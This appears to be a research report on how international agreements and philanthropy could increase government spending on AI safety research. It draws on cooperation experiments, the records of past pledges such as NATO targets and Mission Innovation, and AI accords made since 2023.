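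The experiment also shows that uncertainty doesn't always destroy cooperation. Real groups facing the widest range contributed a total of $101.40, close to the roughly $107 that would have been best for the group as a whole. Purely selfish players would have contributed about $11. But even the best total would have given the groups only a 44% chance of avoiding disaster. In such a case, the main obstacle is the cost of safety, and cheaper safety methods would help more than better diplomacy.

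Larger stakes can make up for wider uncertainty. If Barrett and Dannenberg's players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, another chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with a range of 100 to 200, the same as it was in the 145-to-155 case. A large country that could lose trillions of dollars may therefore have enough reason to pay despite great uncertainty, as the calibrated studies suggest for the United States. Uncertainty is more of an obstacle for smaller countries, or for governments that think the loss would be modest.

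The case for measurement research is therefore weaker than the first experiments suggest, but the same work can also help developers find and fix problems. Suppose a $10 million grant for measuring danger does half as much direct good as other safety research. In the original example, it is still the better choice if it also raises the chance of an agreement by 0.16 percentage points. The first few grants might not raise that chance at all, since the experiments suggest that cooperation improves only when the uncertainty is already small.

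### Talks, interim targets and disasters

Talking helps when players know the threshold. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, three of the six players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Those who had paid nothing were therefore richer when all six could choose freely, but they still paid much less than the others. In another version, players could make two nonbinding announcements of how much they intended to give in total. These greatly improved the chance of success, because richer players used them to offer more and poorer players believed them. This is a reason to fund talks about how to divide the cost, at least where countries agree on how much they need to spend.

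Talk is less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. In several such games, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged. If governments behave the same way, a pledge made under that uncertainty should get a lower q.

An agreement can set a known target even if scientists cannot identify one. In another experiment by Milinski's group, requiring players to reach an interim target halfway through the game modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one. A spending agreement could work similarly, for example by taking effect only once its members have committed $1 billion and setting the next target two years later. A government would then know whether its contribution was needed to reach the target. The effect might be weaker than in the game, because governments would lose less by missing such a target than players lose in the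 game's disaster.

A frightening accident may not lead to lasting cooperation. In Milinski's latest experiment, simulated climate disasters raised contributions only briefly and did not make groups more successful, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). Players who held back profited because cooperative players made up for what they withheld. A donor who plans to wait for an accident before funding coordination should therefore expect only a short opportunity, and would need a draft agreement ready.

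### Students, small stakes and governments

Players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment took home about $20 on average, including $10 for turning up. People may be more generous with sums this small than a finance ministry is with billions. But a government has far more to lose from a disaster, so it isn't clear whether the games make cooperation seem easier or harder than it is.

The games also leave out rivalry. A player who contributes nothing saves money but gains no power over the others, whereas an AI developer that spends less on safety may finish ahead of its rivals. The results therefore apply better to coordinating safety spending among governments whose countries have no leading AI companies than to an agreement between the United States and China.

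In the games, each player decides alone and pays within minutes. A negotiator answers to voters, who can see what other countries have agreed to pay and may punish a leader for accepting a larger share. The pledge must then pass a budget vote every year, possibly under a government that never supported it.

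## What past international spending agreements achieved

Governments have often pledged to spend more on shared problems, and their budgets show what they spent afterwards. These records help estimate q, the share of a pledge that counts, and roughly how often such agreements happen.

### How often treaties work

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the first systematic review of what treaties achieve, which their team published in 2022. The team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty between more than two countries. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

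Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Child labour, for example, tended to increase under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

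Outside trade and finance, treaties did better only if they included enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also tended to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, which is another reason to start an AI agreement with few members.

The effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal, in which case talks have some value of their own. But governments may also sign a treaty when they have already decided to change course.

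The link with enforcement has a similar weakness, because states probably accept sanctions most readily where they already expect to comply. The team also converted each result into a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. This puts effects on child labour and pollution on one scale, but a tiny effect in a large sample can score as high as a big effect in a small one. The review is therefore a reason to doubt that a typical agreement changes much, but it can't supply a figure for q, which can instead be estimated from pledges made in money.

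### The pledge to double clean-energy research

The closest parallel to a pledge on AI safety research is Mission Innovation, which governments launched at the Paris climate conference in 2015. Eco-Business' *20 major economies to double clean energy R&D* reported that 20 countries would double their clean-energy research budgets in five years, from about $10 billion to $20 billion a year. But by Mission Innovation's own account, members agreed only to "seek to double" their spending.

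ITIF's *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023) checked the results against data from the International Energy Agency (IEA). ITIF, an American think tank, had called for a pledge of this kind before governments made one. In its figures, which cover 19 countries and the European Union, yearly spending rose from $21.1 billion in 2015 to $26.8 billion in 2020, after inflation. The members therefore delivered $5.7 billion of a promised $21.1 billion increase, or 27%. ITIF's own headline figure is 16%, which appears to be a simple average that gives Chile's $13 million budget the same weight as the United States' $6.9 billion. Only the United Kingdom doubled its spending, and six countries cut theirs.

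The members' own reports show better results. Mission Innovation lists Chile, Norway and Japan among the countries that doubled their spending, whereas ITIF's table shows that spending fell 52% in Chile and 1% in Norway, and rose 15% in Japan. Gallagher and Myslikova, in *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation*, put the total increase at almost 40% and call the programme a success.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. *From fossil to low carbon* (Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) explains that members submit their own data and decide what counts as clean energy. Australia and Canada include nuclear research, Canada also includes some work on oil, gas and coal, and China includes "clean coal". A pledge on AI safety would have the same problem, probably a worse one, because people agree even less about what safety research is.

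Some of the increase may have happened without the pledge. *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation* (University of California, Berkeley) reports that energy research funding in seven major economies grew by 84% between 2001 and 2018, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, spending would have risen by 20% in five years, and the pledge would account for seven or eight of the 27 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues find that global spending had levelled off after 2009. If it would otherwise have stayed flat, the pledge could account for the entire increase. Between about 8% and 27% of the promised money was therefore additional to what governments would have spent without the pledge.

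The study behind the Berkeley announcement, *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (2022), somewhat supports the higher figure. It finds a sudden change in the growth of clean-energy research funding around Mission Innovation, and a more gradual one linked to competition with China. These are correlations, and governments that joined may already have planned to spend more. One of the researchers says in Cipher's *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022) that smaller economies did not significantly increase their funding.

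Little besides annual reports held members to the pledge, and ITIF found no usable data for five of them, including China and India. When members renewed the programme in 2021, they dropped the doubling target. According to Enlit, the IEA found that government spending on energy research still rose by 10% a year for seven years before its recent pause, enough to nearly double it, though much of the growth probably came after the pledge had expired. Governments have also spent more without a pledge when they were frightened. The IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* puts public spending on energy research in IEA member countries at about 0.05% of GDP, half the level that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s.

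### NATO's spending targets

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2% of its GDP on defence. *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?* (Blum and Potrafke, 2019) reports that by 2014 military spending was at a historic low relative to GDP, and only the United States, Greece and the United Kingdom were above 2%. National leaders adopted the target themselves at a summit in Wales in September 2014. Members below 2% promised to stop cutting defence spending and to aim for the target within ten years. The promise was not legally binding and set no penalties. Four years later, only Estonia and Latvia had joined the three countries above 2%.

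Spending then rose more than the pledge required. NATO (2026) reports that European members and Canada raised defence spending from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, or 0.9 points rather than the 0.6 needed to meet the target. DW reported that every member said it had reached 2% in 2025, but later figures in *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, show that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had not.

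Most of this increase cannot be attributed to the pledge. Russia annexed Crimea six months before the Wales summit and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Haesebrouck (2022) compared members' spending in the first five years after the summit and found that the Russian threat was the most important reason for raising defence budgets. The 2006 agreement set the same target without the same threat, and spending continued to fall.

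Differences between countries support the same conclusion. Between 2014 and 2024, military spending as a share of GDP more than tripled in Lithuania and Latvia, which border Russia. It rose by 26% in Italy, 15% in Spain and 10% in France, an average of 17%. European members and Canada together needed a 43% increase to reach the target. If the pledge caused the whole rise in the three countries farther from Russia, it produced about 40% of the promised increase there. That estimate is probably too high, because these governments were also reacting to Russia and to American pressure. The lower end of the range is zero, which would mean the pledge had no effect.

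Changes of government also weakened the pledge. Blum and Potrafke studied 27 members from 2010 to 2018 and found that those below 2% raised spending more slowly after a large change of government, such as a move from right to left. They suggest that a new government loses less reputation by ignoring its predecessor's promise. A ten-year AI safety pledge would have to survive several elections in most democracies.

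In 2025 NATO members adopted a target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure and cyber security. ICDS expects five members to exceed the 3.5% core defence target in 2026. Four of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) border Russia or Belarus, and the fifth, Greece, has a long-standing dispute with Turkey. Spain rejects the 5% target.

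Governments can easily relabel other spending to fit the looser category. Italy, for example, has considered counting a long-planned bridge to Sicily as a security project, and ICDS notes that NATO's official figures leave this category out. NATO defines core defence spending in detail, including military pensions, for example, but excluding civil defence. A donor could fund work on an equally detailed definition of AI safety spending, ideally before governments start to negotiate over it.

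### The 0.7% aid target

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid by the middle of the decade. On average they gave about a third of one per cent then, and they still did in 2024, when only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target. The United States never accepted the target.

Judged by the average, the additional share is close to zero. It could be somewhat higher, because the target may have stopped aid from falling further after the Cold War, when donors had less strategic reason to give. The target clearly gave campaigners in some countries a number to demand. The United Kingdom reached 0.7% in 2013 and wrote it into law two years later, but cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, when the pandemic had strained its finances. Even a domestic law did not protect the target, because it only required ministers to explain to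 Parliament why they had missed it.

### Agreements that pool money

Members of a pooled fund can see at once who has not paid. The most successful example is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into it to cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries. Each donor's share follows the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and donors have paid most of what they owed.

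According to *Lessons for COP30*, the Montreal Protocol was an exception among environmental treaties and phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. Its members had strong reasons to stay. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to set up the fund, and countries outside the treaty could not trade the controlled chemicals with its members. These trade restrictions fit the 2022 review's finding on enforcement. Some donors may have taken their contributions from existing aid budgets, even though under the treaty the money should be additional. It seems plausible that 50% to 80% of the money was additional, but this range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

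CERN has lasted since 1954. Member states pay in proportion to their national income, and a two-thirds vote can expel one that doesn't meet its obligations. Members also have a reason to pay because none could afford the Large Hadron Collider alone. But some of the spending on CERN replaced spending on national research. Britain closed its own two particle accelerators in 1977 and 1978 as it concentrated on CERN. A joint AI safety laboratory could draw staff and money from national safety institutes in the same way.

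ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a pooled project that has kept its members but is running very late. The European Union and six countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the agreement in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in about 2016. The cost has since grown several times over, and the current plan is to begin research in 2034. Members supply most of their shares as components, which lets each steer contracts to its own companies but makes the reactor much harder to assemble. In 2008 the US Congress provided only about $11 million of the $160 million planned for that year. The United States stayed in the project, but signing the treaty had not bound Congress's yearly budget.

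The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, is the best precedent for a donor who wants to start a fund. It began in January 2017 with $460 million. The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust each gave $100 million, and Germany, Japan and Norway gave most of the rest. The governments added about $1.30 for every dollar from the two foundations, which would make c about −1.3 if none of that money would otherwise have gone to similar research. Some of it probably would have, because the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic had already convinced many governments that they needed such vaccines.

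CEPI could fund Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of the outbreak because it already existed. But the pandemic did not make later fundraising easy. In 2022 it asked for $3.5 billion for the next five years, and a summit that March raised only about $1.5 billion, including $300 million from the same two foundations.

### A range for q

| Agreement | Promised | Delivered | Additional share | What held it together |
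|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Innovation (2015) | Double research budgets in five years | 27% of the promised increase | 0.08–0.27 | Annual reports, which some members did not supply |
| NATO (2014) | 2% of GDP within ten years | 2.3% on average by 2025 | 0–0.4 | The Russian threat and American pressure |
| Aid target (1970) | 0.7% of national income | About 0.33% in 2024 | 0–0.1 | Public support in a few countries |
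| Multilateral Fund (1990) | A fixed share for each donor | Most of the money due | 0.5–0.8 | Trade restrictions and a fixed formula |
| CERN (1954) and ITER (2006) | A fixed share for each member | Most of the money or parts due, very late for ITER | 0.3–0.8 | A machine that no member could afford alone |
| CEPI (2017) | $460 million to start | Most of the money promised | 0.4–0.8 | A small group of committed founders |

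The first three agreements set targets for national budgets, and their additional shares mostly fall between 0.05 and 0.3. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable for the pooled funds, although only the estimates for Mission Innovation and NATO come from spending data. The range for pooled funds may also be too high, because a fund that nobody paid into would not be well known enough to be on the list.

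These shares overstate q if governments spend the additional money less well than the donor would. The records contain little evidence on how well they spend it. If governments spend half as well as the donor, q is about 0.03 to 0.15 for a budget target and 0.2 to 0.4 for a pooled fund, so the 0.5 in the original example was optimistic even for a pooled fund.

The same cases give a rough idea of how often such agreements happen. If NATO's agreements of 2006, 2014 and 2025 are counted separately, there were nine in the 72 years from 1954 to 2025, or one every eight years. That rate implies about 0.6 new agreements in the next five years. If AI safety is one of ten issues with an equal claim on governments' attention, its chance of getting one in that time is about 6%. The true chance could easily be several times higher or lower. The list leaves out less famous agreements, and AI now gets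 more attention than most issues.

### What donors contributed

The strongest case for philanthropy in this field is the work behind the Nunn–Lugar programme. In late 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with long-range nuclear weapons in four of its republics. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had paid for a Harvard study of the danger and for meetings between experts and members of Congress. On 19 November Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the government spend up to $400 million from the defence budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

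The programme later deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons on their territory. It is much less clear how much of this would have happened without Carnegie. An attempted coup in Moscow that August had alarmed Washington, and Nunn had already backed a larger aid plan that failed earlier in November. The study probably helped the senators design a better plan and win over their colleagues, but they were already looking for a plan before the briefing.

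The cost is also uncertain, because Carnegie paid for the study as part of a much wider programme on avoiding nuclear war. If the relevant grants came to $5 million and raised the chance of the first $400 million by ten percentage points, they brought in $40 million on average, or $8 per dollar spent. If they raised it by only one point, they brought in $4 million, less than they cost. Nobody can tell from the history which figure is closer to the truth.

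The Pugwash conferences are the best-known example of Track II dialogue. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting in 1957, which brought 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Foundations later supported the conferences and related talks. The organisation and its president, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the meetings with helping make several arms control treaties possible.

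The 1963 test ban treaty has a mixed record. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil to check for secret underground tests. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors as a partial substitute, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The scientists' idea had clearly reached the top of both governments, but the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests.

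The evidence that Pugwash influenced policy is stronger for missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would drive the arms race. Soviet scientists had been hearing that argument from American colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller study group. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences, though by then the Soviet government also had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better system. Neither treaty required anyone to pay for research, so these cases help show whether talks can change policy, but not how much money they raise.

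Donors still pay for this kind of work, and it can cost very little. Founders Pledge, a charity, says in *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* that it gave $200,000 to the Pacific Forum, a research institute, when the only dialogue between the United States and China on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse. It credits the grant with keeping communication open. Like Carnegie's admirers, Founders Pledge has a reason to present the grant favorably, and it does not say whether another funder would have provided the money.

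Because case histories mostly cover successes, they can leave out most of the cost. Suppose foundations pay for 20 dialogues at $1 million each and one of them leads to a treaty. A history of the successful dialogue would put the treaty's cost at $1 million, although the foundations spent $20 million. If governments had a 50% chance of reaching the treaty anyway, the cost of one additional treaty is $40 million. A donor could correct for this by listing all the dialogues that foundations funded on a subject in a given decade and checking how many affected an agreement. This work would cost little compared with the grants it could inform.

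### A pledge of 1% of GDP

In *International agreements to spend*, Hillebrandt reviews pledges to spend a share of GDP on public goods, including the aid and NATO targets, and proposes a new pledge of 1% of GDP to reduce global risks. Hillebrandt argues that such agreements are large and help overcome free riding. They can also support differential technological development, the speeding up of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

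World output is over $100 trillion a year, so the pledge would come to more than $1 trillion a year if every country joined. Even if AI safety got only one hundredth of that, it would receive about $10 billion in the first year. The target is easy to explain and grows with the economy, but it would need a definition of "global risk reduction", a much vaguer category than foreign aid or defence. Governments could count much of what they already spend on public health, disaster relief and climate policy, so q might be at the low end of the range for budget targets or below it.

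### The break-even probability with historical values

The table applies these ranges to the donor with $10 million and crowding out of 0.2. The last column also accounts for diminishing returns, again with existing spending of $1.25 billion, and for the 20% yearly loss from delay. The assumed delay before money arrives is five years for a budget target and two years for a pooled fund.

| Agreement | q | Simple break-even probability | With diminishing returns and delay |
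|---|---|---|---|
| Budget target worth $5 billion | 0.03–0.15 | 1.1–5.3 points | 4.2–17 points |
| Pooled fund of $500 million | 0.2–0.4 | 4–8 points | 6.7–13 points |
| A pledge of 1% of GDP, with $10 billion for AI safety | 0.03–0.15 | 0.5–2.7 points | 2.5–9.1 points |

A larger share of the pledges to a pooled fund becomes additional research, but judging by past agreements, the fund would be much smaller, so the two effects roughly cancel. The pledge of 1% of GDP has the lowest break-even probability because of its size, which would also make it the hardest to negotiate.

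These increases would be hard to achieve. If the chance of an agreement is 6% without the gift, a 4.2-point rise would increase it by more than two thirds. At the rate Kang estimated for unopposed lobbying of the US Congress, $10 million would raise the chance by at most four points, and persuading several governments is probably harder. For the budget target, a $200,000 dialogue would break even with a rise of only 0.08 to 0.34 points.

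The figures for a pooled fund are based on the donor paying for the talks that create it. Like CEPI's founding foundations, the donor can instead put the $10 million into the fund, where it still pays for research. If the fund chooses projects 10% less well than the donor would, the donor gives up the equivalent of $0.8 million of research. With a q of 0.3, the simple break-even probability then falls to about 0.5 points.

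## International coordination on AI safety spending since 2023

Governments and AI companies have signed agreements on AI safety since 2023, mostly on testing, audits and incident reporting. Of the main ones, only the British-led Alignment Project pooled money for research. Its £27 million (about $36 million) is roughly 7% of the $500 million assumed for a pooled fund in the historical comparison.

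### Proposals for larger sums

The one-third floor dates from October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and a group of co-authors proposed it for public funders and large technology companies. The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting made almost the same demand. A company that spends 5% of its research budget on safety, roughly the baseline in Gan's race model, would have to spend almost seven times as much to meet the floor. The extra money would be about 5.7 times the company's present safety budget, but with logarithmic returns it would achieve only as much as 1.9 times that budget would at today's rate of return.

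If the total budget stayed the same, the company would also have to cut the rest of its research by 30%. If only one company adopted the floor, it would make this cut while its rivals kept their full budgets. None of the agreements described below contains a floor of any size.

In September 2024 the IDAIS scientists proposed global funds for safety and verification research. States, companies and philanthropists would pay into the funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Unlike a spending floor, the funds would not let a company meet its share by relabelling its own work as safety research. But the scientists did not say how to divide the cost, and the public-good model predicts the most trouble over that division.

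*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a joint laboratory called the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and large computing resources, and would study advanced models under agreements with the companies that built them. Ho and colleagues modeled it on CERN and ITER but did not think it had to be intergovernmental. They expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it. Members could share ownership of valuable by-products, which would give other countries a commercial reason to join.

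Ho and colleagues' main doubt is about efficiency, because the laboratory might hire safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, where they may be more useful. If it employs 500 people, 300 of them from company safety teams, and the companies replace only half of those who leave, the world gains 350 safety researchers, so q cannot be above 0.7. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a company.

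Access to models is the other obstacle. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or train an imitation on its outputs. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest matching each researcher's access to the task. Researchers can do many safety tests through the interface customers use. Interpretability work needs the weights, but often not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a joint laboratory would be the best way to pay for safety research.

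### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new contributions of £12 million brought the total to £27 million by February 2026. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the funded projects are in eight countries. The average grant is about £450,000.

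One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A second grant went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which studies how to design the rules around AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget.

The UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers, itself included:

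| Type of backer | Who | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI: £5.6 million |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

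OpenAI contributed 21% of the total and almost half of the money that arrived after the launch. The other shares are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the British government paid for each pound from others.

The later contributions almost certainly increased the number of grants. At the average grant size, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. It is less clear whether the contributions increased total spending on safety research. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, described the company's contribution as a complement to its internal alignment work. That suggests, but doesn't show, that OpenAI left its own safety budget unchanged. Some of the other backers, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, exist to fund this kind of work and would probably have spent the money on other safety projects.

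The additional share is 0.21 if only OpenAI's money was additional, and 0.44 if all the money that arrived after the launch was. The true share could be higher, because the public bodies, companies and charities that gave the first £15 million might not otherwise have spent all of it on safety research. For older pooled funds, the range is 0.4 to 0.8, so the first figure is below the range and the second is near the bottom of it.

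A donor could also have added research money directly by funding the best of the 41 shortlisted proposals that the institute turned down for this project. This would not have required a search for new applicants, and the proposals had already passed a first check of relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. They are probably weaker on average than the other 60, which reviewers preferred.

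In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. By August, the institute had closed applications and written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said it had awarded the full £27 million in the first round, so the fund had probably run out. Unless members of a pooled fund pledge money for several years, they have to be persuaded again before each round.

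### Agreements on testing and audits

Governments have agreed on testing far more readily than on funding. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government announced a plan for governments and companies to test models before and after release. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from the next summit, uses looser language. Its signatories express an intent to "take steps" towards a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" joint evaluations and shared data sets.

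| Agreement | Who signed or joined | Main content | Sum for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | Governments and companies | Tests before and after release | None |
| Seoul statement of intent, May 2024 | Governments | Steps towards shared methods and evaluations | None |
| Alignment Project, from July 2025 | Public bodies, companies, charities and investors | Research grants | £27 million |
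| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | An appeal for compulsory testing and common standards | None |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Contact over AI incidents | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls and independent audits | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | A common framework for evaluation, and incident reporting | None |

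The 21-country appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to a plan for a permanent organisation. The countries' leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. They also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Both would cost money, but the leaders don't say who would pay.

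Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later.

The Paris text is more specific about what developers will do. They promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The nearest thing to a financial commitment in the version from the Dutch government is developers' promise to work on a governance structure with "adequate resources", a term each company could interpret for itself.

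On 29 September, US President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its commitments are only "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Duball concludes that the United States will stay with self-regulation.

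Commitments to test can still raise spending. In an invented example, an independent audit costs $2 million per model, and each of the six companies releases five models a year. The audits would cost $60 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has raised in total. Most of that would buy routine checks rather than new methods, and companies already pay for some of those checks. If a tenth of the money counted as additional research, five years of audits would add $30 million. With crowding out of 0.2, a $1 million grant towards a law requiring audits would break even if it raised the chance of the law passing by about 2.7 percentage points. The grant might be worth more if audits led companies to fix dangerous models before release.

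### The United States and China

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for participants in a July dialogue, describes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, as moving further apart at that summer's meetings. But Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that more than 1,100 employees and leaders of AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to manage AI.

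The September summit went better than the summer meetings. According to the Chinese account in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. They agreed on the incident channel that Wu reported. The White House also says both leaders will use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts interviewed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries face a shared danger but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

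A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This may be consistent with the summit agreement, because a government that regards AI as a contest can want an incident channel but still refuse joint research. The channel costs almost nothing and lets each government question or warn the other when something goes wrong. Joint research takes money and technical staff, and could reveal how advanced each side's systems are.

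Official contact on AI is also quite new. The two presidents first discussed AI in 2023, and their governments held their first dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Since then they have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and on the incident channel, but not on any joint spending.

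American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. A donor can therefore fund some joint research between universities without a treaty, although the researchers have to follow export controls and check their partners' links to the military.

### Research areas open to rivals

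Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint safety research. It could speed up AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They apply these to four areas of work:

| Area | Example | An important risk | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
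| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments shape standards to favour their own companies | Stay with knowledge that both sides already have |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Put safeguards on its use |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Testers reveal how to get the best performance from a model | Test less sensitive things, such as false or biased answers |

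They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification often confirms something the developer already knows, so it need not make anyone's models more capable. Governments can also limit what inspectors learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Evaluations are riskier to share because good testers try to find the most that a model can do, and a technique they share with a rival could be equally useful for building better models. For example, asking a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

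The Cold War offers encouraging precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear verification methods together, which helped them advance arms control. In the early 1960s the Americans also shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries gained if neither had an accident. An AI safety method that doesn't improve performance might meet the same two conditions.

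Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of each area but not how much good it would do. Some of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which helps organise the IDAIS meetings, where scientists have asked for verification research. Their ranking still seems reasonable because it follows from the kind of information each activity needs.

The easier areas are also fairly cheap, which is a problem for a donor. Writing a common definition of an incident takes a few experts and a lot of meetings, while a shared computing cluster could cost billions of dollars. ΔS is therefore likely to be small for an agreement between the United States and China. If they set up a $50 million verification programme and q were 0.3, it would add $15 million of research. To break even, a $10 million grant for the talks would have to raise the programme's chance by 53 percentage points, and a $200,000 dialogue would have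 to raise it by 1.1 points. The stronger argument for such a programme is that working verification tools could make a larger agreement possible later.

### What coordination work costs

The Astralis Foundation's 2026 open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers around $10 million from the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. Applications closed on 23 October. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, which gives a good idea of what such projects cost. At those sizes, the money pays for between five and 100 projects.

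The foundation has in mind countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada. It argues that their role in the chip supply, their capital and their scientific talent give them influence, and that they could act as independent testers or as neutral verifiers of an agreement. It wants projects that help these countries recognise the stakes, build influence, use it for safety, help the great powers coordinate, or bring more people into the field. A proposal for joint safety spending could fit several of these categories, but none is devoted to it.

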